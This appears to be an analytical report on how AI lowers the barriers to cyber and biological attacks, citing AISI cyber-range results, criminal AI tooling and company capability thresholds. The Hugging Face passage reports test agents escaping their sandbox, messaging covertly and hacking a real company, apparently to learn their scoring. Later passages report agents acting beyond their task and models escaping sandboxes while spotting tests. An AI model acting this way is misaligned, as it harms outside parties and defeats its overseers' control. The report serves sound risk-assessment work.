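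Three victims outside Ukraine together lost nearly $1 billion, according to the indictment. One, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost its most important computer systems for about a week. The shipping company Maersk spent roughly another $300 million on recovery, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018). The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), so these losses of about $1.3 billion were part of the other 20%. Estimates of the worldwide cost run as high as $10 billion, according to CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* (2020).

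Stuxnet was difficult largely because its makers wanted to damage one plant without anyone noticing. NotPetya's makers did not need that precision, and the lack of it increased the damage. A small group that does not care whom it hurts can therefore skip some of the hardest work that Slayton and Smeets describe. But no small group without state support caused billions of dollars of damage in any of these cases. The known harm was also mostly financial loss and disrupted services, far less than a mass-casualty biological attack would cause.

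### Copying a finished tool

When people can copy a tool, the difficulty of making it no longer limits how many can use it. Suppose 1,000 groups want a tool and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to make it. If every group has to make its own, as with a biological agent, on average one group will have it. If every group that succeeds publishes its work, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed and all 1,000 will have the tool, so the average is 632 groups. Even if each successful group has only a 1 in 10 chance of letting the tool out, the average is about 96.

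Other criminals got Mirai's source code because one of its creators posted it. A tool can also leak from an organisation that wants to keep it secret. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, NotPetya spread through a flaw in Microsoft software that a leak of NSA tools had made public. The GRU could therefore benefit from work that the NSA had paid for. A small group could do the same if a member knew enough to adapt what had leaked.

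An attack program loses its value as people patch the flaw it relies on. Smeets concludes that a state needs to produce cyber weapons continuously, because any one of them may suddenly become useless. Patching matters less to an attacker who will accept any victim, because an old program can remain useful for as long as enough people ignore warnings to update. WannaCry hit the NHS two months after the first such warning.

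### Buying what a group cannot build

A group can also pay for what it cannot make or find. DeSombre and colleagues divide the ability to carry out cyber attacks into five parts: finding flaws and ways to exploit them, writing malicious programs, running the infrastructure that controls those programs, managing the operation, and training and supporting the people involved. Criminals sell help with all five. Some forums provide tutorials and customer support, and some ransomware gangs recruit affiliates to carry out attacks with the gang's program.

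This market lets people who have never met divide the work between them. A small group needs to be good only at the parts it cannot buy. If a group in the earlier seven-step example could buy four of the steps from sellers who deliver what they promise 95% of the time, its chance of completing all seven in a single attempt would rise from 0.8% to about 10% without its members learning anything new.

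The best products are harder to buy. DeSombre and colleagues find that markets open to everyone offer basic capabilities at best, some of doubtful quality, while the better criminal markets admit only people whom existing members trust. Companies that sell complete break-in services have much more advanced tools, but they deal only with approved customers such as government agencies. The Israeli company NSO Group, one of the best known, has supported operations in 45 countries. A small group with money but no reputation may therefore be able to buy only the cheaper products. DeSombre and colleagues still describe the barrier to entry as "much more of a gradual rise than a steep cliff", and expect it to become more gradual.

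Buying also creates risks, because the seller may cheat the group or be an undercover police officer. Each purchase therefore adds somebody who could expose the plan, as each recruit did in the leak model. A seller is probably less of a risk to the group than a recruit, because the group does not have to tell a seller what it intends to do.

### What a failed attempt costs

At the White House briefing on WannaCry, Jeanette Manfra of the Department of Homeland Security said that attackers have to be right only once, while defenders have to be right all the time. Smeets cites a reply from Matthew Monte, who has worked in US intelligence, that attackers need preparation and a great many failures to be right even once. This is a good correction to the idea that attacks are effortless, but as the earlier formula for retries showed, repeated failure is much less of an obstacle when it rarely leads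 to discovery.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and one failure in ten leads to discovery and ends the campaign, the attacker has a 9% chance of ever succeeding. The chance rises to 91% if only one failure in 1,000 leads to discovery. An attempt on a computer network can take little time and use up no materials, and the attacker may be in a country whose police will not act. A failed laboratory attempt usually wastes days of work and some supplies.

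The North Korean team's record shows that an attacker can fail repeatedly and still carry on. According to the Justice Department, the team tried to steal at least $1 billion from banks between 2015 and 2018, and succeeded in taking $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. It also tried and failed to break into the computers of the defence company Lockheed Martin. When a reporter asked what consequences North Korea would face for WannaCry, Bossert admitted that the United States had few ways left to put pressure on it.

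A state gave that team protection that a small group does not have. The creators of Mirai lived in the United States and pleaded guilty within about 16 months of starting work together. But arrest can come too late to prevent harm. One of them, Paras Jha, also admitted to attacking Rutgers University over almost two years, sometimes shutting down the system students used to submit their work, for days at a time.

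Being able to fail with little loss helps attackers most when any victim will do. An attacker who needs to get into one particular network may alert its defenders with the first failed attempt. This may be why Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested their program so extensively beforehand, which is more work that a less selective attacker can avoid.

### Damage to a particular target

Someone who obtains a copy of an attack program learns nothing from it about a different target. Slayton writes that break-ins are often cheap, but that producing a particular effect on machinery requires understanding the physical process the computers control. Stuxnet's makers designed it around the equipment at Natanz, so a copy would be much less useful against another kind of plant. Not knowing the target can limit even attackers who only want to destroy data. Buchanan describes a 2014 attack on the casino company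 Sands in which the intruders wiped many computers but did not understand the network well enough to reach more.

Difficulty therefore does most to prevent cyber attacks that cause lasting damage to machinery. Temporary disruption is easier. Buchanan considers disabling a power grid for a long time far more complex than briefly locking somebody out of a computer. The Ukrainian blackouts lie between the two. The Justice Department attributes them to the same GRU unit as NotPetya, and that unit had years of practice and a state's resources.

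As in biology, an insider could get past much of this barrier. An engineer at a plant already has the knowledge that Stuxnet's makers needed spies to collect, and a small group with such an engineer could try to buy the rest.

Attackers can also endanger people without damaging any machinery. During the NotPetya attack, hospitals in Pennsylvania lost access to patient histories, laboratory records, and systems used in surgery and cardiology. The attackers could cause this without knowing how a hospital works, or even that they would hit one.

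Experts disagree about whether a group without state support could take down critical infrastructure, and Smeets argues that nobody has done the work needed to find out. In 2006, Robert Harney and his colleagues published a list of almost 200 tasks required to build a first nuclear bomb. Smeets wants a similar study of cyber weapons, because without one policymakers cannot tell whether a group such as the Islamic State could develop and use them. Such a list would need frequent revision, since AI can already do some of the work that once required a programmer.

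## How AI changes the labour that a cyber attack needs

Stuxnet was expensive mainly because it needed many skilled people. AI agents now do some of this kind of work. If they can do most of it, fewer targets will be safe just because small groups lack staff.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how much of this work AI models can do alone. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where people or AI systems practise attack and defence.

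### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

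AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a second range that focuses on industrial systems and that no model had completed before.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better on The Last Ones about 18% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

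These results weaken the argument that a long chain of steps is a strong barrier. Olvera's seven-step example gave each step a 50% chance of success, and at that rate the chance of completing 32 steps would be about 1 in 4 billion. If the steps are independent, a model that completes the chain in 30% of attempts succeeds at each step about 96% of the time, and one that completes it in 60% succeeds about 98% of the time. Models reach such high rates partly because they can retry failed steps. At these rates, a small improvement at each step can double the chance of completing the chain.

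An attacker could also repeat the whole attempt, but on a real network a failure might alert the defenders. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and half of all failures end the campaign, the earlier formula for retries gives a 46% chance of ever succeeding. If only one failure in ten ends it, the chance is 81%. With a 60% chance of success per attempt, these chances rise to 75% and 94%.

The range cannot show how often failed attempts would be discovered, because it has no active defenders and the model is not penalised for setting off alerts. The attack also starts after somebody has gained access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access. Twenty hours is half a working week for one person, so finishing the range is weak evidence that AI could replace a team that works for months.

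### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

AISI also has a set of shorter tasks that each test a narrow skill. It estimates how long an expert would take on each one, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for progress since late 2024. The tasks that models can complete would become almost three times as long in a year at the first rate, and almost six times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI did not know whether these models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. METR's results for software work in general imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

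The test is now almost too easy to measure the newest models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. To compare models over time, AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, and it expects that a higher limit would improve the scores. But the tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs.

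The time an expert needs for a task is also an imperfect measure of how difficult it is for a machine. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of one of OpenAI's newer models, reports a similar mismatch in tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Chance may explain part of this pattern, but labels like these are evidently only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "elite".

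### A range with stronger defences

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier range, it had no deliberate weak path for the attacker to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of runs at 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve the range in any of its runs.

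The range had taken five months to build, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built some of their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This suggests that AI can do more than repeat attacks that people have already worked out.

The work was also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The military commander whom Smeets quoted said his main problem was people. Almost any group could now afford the labour for the part of an attack that this range covers, if it had the same model without its safeguards.

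AISI had switched those safeguards off for the test. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. It had automated protection but no security team, and AISI had disabled one Windows security feature for technical reasons. An error in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test attacks from outside the network as well as from inside.

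The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable as a description of the models' ability, since better supporting software or human guidance could improve their performance. But the models might succeed less often against a well-defended company, because the set-up error made the test easier and a real security team would have had most of a day to notice the median run.

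Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes a similar distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He does not think the results prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that they are evidence it could evade a capable security team. But the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

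### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, and Claude did most of the technical work in between. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, treats the case as the point at which AI went from assisting hackers to acting as the operator.

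If AI does 80% to 90% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. But one untrained person could not necessarily run an operation that used to take ten experts, because the remaining work includes the decisions that need the most judgment. The operators also had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included login details that did not work or public information presented as an important discovery. Such checks can often be done within minutes, while a novice in a laboratory may take weeks to find out that an AI model's advice was wrong.

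Less skilled attackers now have similar tools. A developer released ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised security testing. It connects AI models to software that can carry out much of an intrusion. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints an alert that criminals have used ARTEX since at least August. According to the FBI, the tool lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, which leaves defenders much less time than the median run on Zero Energy would.

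The clearest case of a small group comes from South Korea, where police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. That is about 13 organisations per suspect. The suspects allegedly stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. The figures show how many victims a small group can reach with such a tool, but not how much the tool helped, because nobody knows what the seven could have done without it. The arrests also show that using such a tool does not remove the risk of being caught.

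Other users of ARTEX probably had more skill. Microsoft linked one campaign to a China-aligned group that tried to get into the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. Investigators confirmed at least 162 successes, or about 7%. Such counts are often uncertain. For another campaign, by a Chinese espionage group, iAfrica reports nine or more breached organisations, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports about 140.

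The campaign against the 2,250 organisations shows why a high failure rate can be misleading. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, a group that can attack only one organisation will probably fail. If agents reduce the labour per attempt enough for the group to attack 100 organisations, each just as hard to break into, it has a 95% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

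Government agencies mostly describe AI as speeding up familiar kinds of attack. The American agency CISA finds that tools like ARTEX increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). The NCSC's annual report reaches a similar conclusion, finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways (ITPro, *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*).

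This is consistent with the original research that AISI observed on Zero Energy, because AISI tested the most capable models on a hardened network, while criminals mostly use cheaper models against neglected systems. As Buchanan argued about human attackers, there is little reason to use a sophisticated method where a simple one works.

The NCSC also warned that Britain should expect an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and it considers China the best equipped to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The warning is therefore mainly about states, and is weaker evidence that a handful of criminals could do the same.

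### An attack that no person planned

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human attacker had told them to. According to Booz Allen's report, the agents found previously unknown weaknesses, escaped the test environment and entered Hugging Face's working network.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that their main aim was apparently to learn how the test scored their work.

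The incident shows that the number of people in a group can be a poor measure of the labour available to it. The team that attacked Hugging Face had about 700 agents and no human members. A human organisation of that size would have to find, pay and train its staff, any of whom might reveal the plan. Copies of an agent don't have to be recruited and already share the same skills.

In the earlier leak model, each extra member made discovery more likely. AI agents don't tell outsiders about a plot as human members might, but they can leave a detailed record, and 70,000 messages and files are far more than most human conspirators would put in writing. A record helps to expose an attack only if somebody reads it in time. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

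The lack of a human attacker also matters for estimates of risk. In Righetti's model, the total stays low partly because few capable people would try an attack. But people's unwillingness does not reduce the risk when agents attack in pursuit of some other goal. In another such case, during a cyber test that AISI reported in August, its own agents took action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests in real time.

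The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence about what a small group could do on purpose, because OpenAI had some of the world's most capable models, a great deal of computing power and a test that called for hacking. But the cost may be less of an obstacle than it seems. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 700 runs would come to about $118,000, not much more than the $95,000 that Fancy Bear spent on infrastructure for its operations around the 2016 election. The comparison is rough because the work was different. A small group would find it harder to get a model that was as capable as OpenAI's and willing to help.

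### Defenders, monitoring and restricted access

Defenders can use the same models, and AISI reports that they have used recent ones to make significant advances in finding software flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched a project worth more than $100 million to help secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Using models to find flaws could favour defenders, because a software company that finds a flaw first can offer the repair to all its customers.

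But the repair protects only those who install it, as WannaCry showed. The NCSC now advises organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days. AI may therefore help well-run organisations but leave badly run ones worse off, because attackers will find neglected systems more quickly.

Companies that host AI models can also refuse requests and monitor users. OpenAI tested its models with requests designed to trick them into giving forbidden cyber help. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky and monitors them more widely. A full attack usually needs many answers, and each refused request gives the company a reason to look more closely at the account. However, these are OpenAI's own tests, and real attackers may find methods that the tests did not include.

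Stolen accounts make monitoring harder, because thieves can move to another stolen account when the provider closes one. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon found one group using ARTEX had stolen other customers' access to AI models and used it to carry out further thefts. Stolen access also removes much of the cost of running agents.

One company's restrictions on its strongest model offer little protection once a competitor has released an equally capable one. Epoch AI describes sceptics who think Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, partly because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber tests. That may be a reason to worry less about Mythos Preview, but it also makes restricting access to it less useful.

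Attackers also don't need models from the leading American companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that Chinese models were the most common on the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that the FBI examined. The FBI attributes this partly to their low cost and lack of visible restrictions. Haigh cites AISI's finding that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones, and expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Providers cannot monitor open-weight models, so restrictions may give defenders a few months. That time is valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems.

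Even that estimate could be too long, because it compares models without accounting for the software used with them. Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Cheap added software then closed the gap between the models (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). Booz Allen wants the United States to speed up its work on AI for attack and defence, and could profit from that as a consultancy, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful. But the result fits AISI's view that better software would raise the scores in AISI's own tests.

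None of AISI's tests measured uplift, because the models worked alone. People using a model can do worse than the model alone, as novices often did in the Scale AI study of biology questions. A criminal with an agent might likewise choose a bad target, misread its reports or interrupt it at the wrong moment. AISI adds that a real attacker would first have to get into the network, and then avoid or outpace anyone watching it. Still, a novice has fewer chances to spoil the work when an agent does nearly all of it than when the novice has to carry out every instruction.

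### The barriers that remain in cyber and in biology

The same progress in AI has affected the two kinds of attack very differently.

| Barrier | Cyber attack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Agents complete long attacks on simulated networks by themselves | AI helps a lot with questions, but trials have found little clear gain in novices' laboratory work |
| People | Copies of an agent can replace part of a team | AI can replace some planners and programmers, but people still do most of the physical work |
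| Equipment | A computer and access to a capable model | A laboratory, supplies and a suitable organism |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Often little time and no materials | Often days of work and some supplies |
| Who might notice | The target's defenders, or the AI provider | Suppliers, colleagues, neighbours, or the AI provider |

In cyber, the need for labour now mainly protects targets that are well defended or that take special knowledge to attack. An agent can search a network for written information, but much of what Stuxnet's makers needed to know was in the heads of the engineers at Natanz. The success on Cooling Tower suggests that industrial systems are not out of reach. But Cooling Tower is a simulation without defenders, so the result is weak evidence that an agent could secretly damage a particular plant.

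AI has reduced the labour needed for biological weapons less than for cyber attacks, because most of the remaining biological work is physical. A thousand copies of a model can write a thousand plans in an afternoon, but growing cells still requires a laboratory and a person or machine to handle them. If automated laboratories become cheap and reliable, biological work will become more like cyber work.

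Cyber attacks face a weaker barrier than biological attacks, but that does not make them more dangerous. Suppose a successful cyber attack is 1,000 times as likely as a successful biological attack, but the biological attack would kill 100,000 times as many people. The cyber attack would then cause 1% as many expected deaths, although it might cause far greater financial losses.

Researchers can also detect change much sooner in cyber than in biology. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November and published the results less than three weeks later. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, but its results came out in 2026, after newer models had overtaken the ones it tested. If AI began to remove the barriers in biology as quickly as it has in cyber, laboratory trials would probably show it only after the models were in use.

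## How risk assessments of AI should use difficulty

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone has time to run a long laboratory trial with it. OpenAI and Anthropic base this decision partly on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Most of these thresholds already depend on difficulty, since they describe a task that some group of people finds too hard today, and the company tests whether its model makes that task feasible.

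### OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what the same people could have got from the tools of 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background".

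Anthropic has a threshold called CB-1 for known types of chemical and biological weapon, and another called CB-2 for novel ones.

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | People with a basic technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a regulated or new one without human intervention |
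| OpenAI, cyber, High | Anyone running cyber operations | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and use of software flaws |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Anyone who can give the model a goal | Exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making and using known types of weapon |
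| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced teams that lack world-leading specialists | Developing a novel weapon from start to finish |

OpenAI also sets a minimum for harm. It tracks only abilities that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company later published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework counts a model as a cyber risk if it significantly lowers "the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increases the impact they can achieve, so a model that helps only experts could still count.

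Anthropic has changed its view of whose abilities matter most. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. *CB Threat Models*, an explainer on one of its models, gives an earlier wording of CB-2, which covered significant help to actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that a model now meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

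The new wording seems harder to meet, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification. A model that let a competent team finish in one year instead of three would help significantly and could add a lot to expected harm, but it might not replace a world-leading specialist.

### Where the latest models stand

In August 2026, OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level in cyber (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

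The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. By August, OpenAI was rewriting that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that revises its rules as its models approach a threshold may have learned something useful or may be lowering its standards, and outsiders need to see both versions to judge which.

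In biology, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, does not have CB-2 capabilities. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the evidence. Teams used Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours on two demanding research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered.

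These results support the view that Mythos 5.2 can't replace a leading specialist, but they are less reassuring about whether it helps one. Doing 15 days' work in 16 hours is more than a sevenfold gain in speed, though the low feasibility scores make it unclear how useful the work was.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross CB-2, but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have crossed it. Righetti's scenario has a clearer threshold, a rise of 10 percentage points in science graduates' success rate in a randomised trial. A company that announces such a number in advance can't easily dismiss a worrying result afterwards, although the number can be badly chosen and the trial may measure the wrong thing.

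### What difficulty shows about each kind of attacker

| Who acts | What difficulty tells an assessor | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | How often attempts are likely to fail, and at which stage | How many people try, and how much harm a rare success does |
| Trained individuals | Which skills they still lack | How many want to attack, and whether an employer's laboratory gives them access |
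| Organised groups | Which skills they must recruit, buy or get from AI | How long they will persist, and whether a member informs on them |
| States | How long a programme may take and what it may cost | Whether the government wants the weapon, and whether others can deter it |
| AI agents without a human attacker | What the agents can do by themselves | Whether they will attack in pursuit of some other goal |

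An assessor can learn little about the rest of the table from a test of novices. Novices may fail at basic tasks that trained people find routine, so the test may end before it reaches the problems that trained people would want help with. A small gain for trained people can also matter as much as a large one for novices, because PhD biologists carry out most of the attacks in Righetti's baseline. The novices in the Active Site trial also don't fully match those in OpenAI's threshold, because the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and someone with a basic technical background may have much more.

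The same problem arises when a company tests experts and draws conclusions about novices. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1-preview model was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack, but that it could not meaningfully help novices. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI says o1-preview can't meaningfully help novices make chemical and biological weapons*, pointed out that the results didn't clearly establish the claim about novices. A novice would probably need coaching in the laboratory, which is different from help with planning.

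Chan and colleagues want researchers to report uplift separately for each kind of user. They expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on information.

Different attackers call for different defences. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a RAND report that sorts attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual to a state nearly as advanced as the United States. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, while states are hard to block but easier to deter because they have more to lose from retaliation. The RAND report covers only events at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, so its advice may apply less well to smaller attacks.

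OpenAI's framework lists several arguments a company can make that an AI agent is safe. One is that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks by itself, which is the argument from difficulty applied to a model instead of a person. The Hugging Face attack shows that this argument no longer works for some kinds of cyber attack, so assessors also need evidence of how models behave when they have the chance to do harm.

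Anthropic collected some evidence of this kind by running Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. The model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. The new model also voiced suspicion more often that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model believes that nobody is testing it.

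### A worked example

The Active Site trial does not show that AI adds no risk, even though its combined estimate of AI's effect on novices' success, 1.42 times with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, is not statistically significant. If expected deaths rise in proportion to novices' success, applying these figures to Righetti's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year gives a central estimate of 840 more deaths a year, with an interval from 520 fewer to 3,240 more.

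| Effect of AI on success | Expected deaths a year | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times (lower bound) | 1,480 | 520 fewer |
| No effect | 2,000 | None |
| 1.42 times (central estimate) | 2,840 | 840 more |
| 2.62 times (upper bound) | 5,240 | 3,240 more |

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- All potential attackers gain as much from AI as the novices in the trial.
- The gain on a whole project is the same as the gain on a typical task.
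- AI does not change how many people try, how often someone stops them or how much harm they do.
- Attackers use models from mid-2025 without safety filters, as the participants did.
- The baseline is correct, although Righetti's own range for it is very wide and covers only deliberate epidemics by very small groups.

The estimates depend heavily on whom AI helps. If it helps everyone except PhD biologists, the central estimate falls from 2,840 deaths to about 2,260, and the upper bound from 5,240 to about 2,990. The trial's estimate for the three core tasks, 1.32, gives 2,640 deaths even if AI helps everyone. But the figures would be too low if easier work led more people to try, or if newer models helped more than those of 2025.

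These numbers measure how much added risk the trial fails to rule out, and they are not forecasts. Righetti uses the US government's value per life, which would put the loss from 840 deaths a year at about $7.4 billion. The trial cost $1.9 million, so a repeat would be worth paying for even if it had only a small chance of improving a decision about safeguards.

Assessors should also look at the estimate and its range, because "not significant" leaves out a lot of information. Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that AI doubles the odds of completing the core tasks. The numbers of successes in the trial justify lowering that to about 28%, but learning only that the result was not significant justifies lowering it only to about 40%.

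Risk assessors should be similarly careful with high benchmark scores. In the Scale AI study, AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions and computer tasks. This doesn't justify multiplying 2,000 deaths by 4.16 to get 8,320, because novices who answer more questions correctly may still be unable to make a virus.

OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find better ways to use it. That is sensible for measuring ability, but it doesn't put a lower bound on danger, because people who use the model may still lack materials, secrecy or any wish to do harm.

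### Marginal risk and open-weight models

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds to what existing tools allow. It is a useful measure because withholding a model achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. But the estimate depends on which tools the assessor includes in the baseline.

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, to decide which dangers to track, but a moving baseline to decide how much protection to require. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when it appeared.

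A baseline that moves with each new model can hide a large total increase in attackers' chance of success. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each makes attackers 10% more likely to succeed than the one before. Every company could describe its own contribution as small, but together the models would make success about 2.6 times as likely. An assessor who compared every model with the same fixed baseline would notice this increase.

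Marginal risk can also be misleading when two companies offer equally capable models. If either company withdrew its model, attackers could use the other, so each model adds almost no risk by itself. If both companies withdrew their models, attackers would lose the help altogether. A single company therefore has good reason to doubt that acting alone would reduce the risk much, but the low marginal risk of each model is a poor reason for a government to leave both unrestricted.

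РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) ("OpenAI is ready to give up superintelligence if humanity cannot control it") describes OpenAI's 30 November proposal for a shared approach to systems that may become much more capable than people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not lose out to careless ones. The proposal is mainly about keeping AI under human control, but the same reasoning applies to the help AI could give with weapons.

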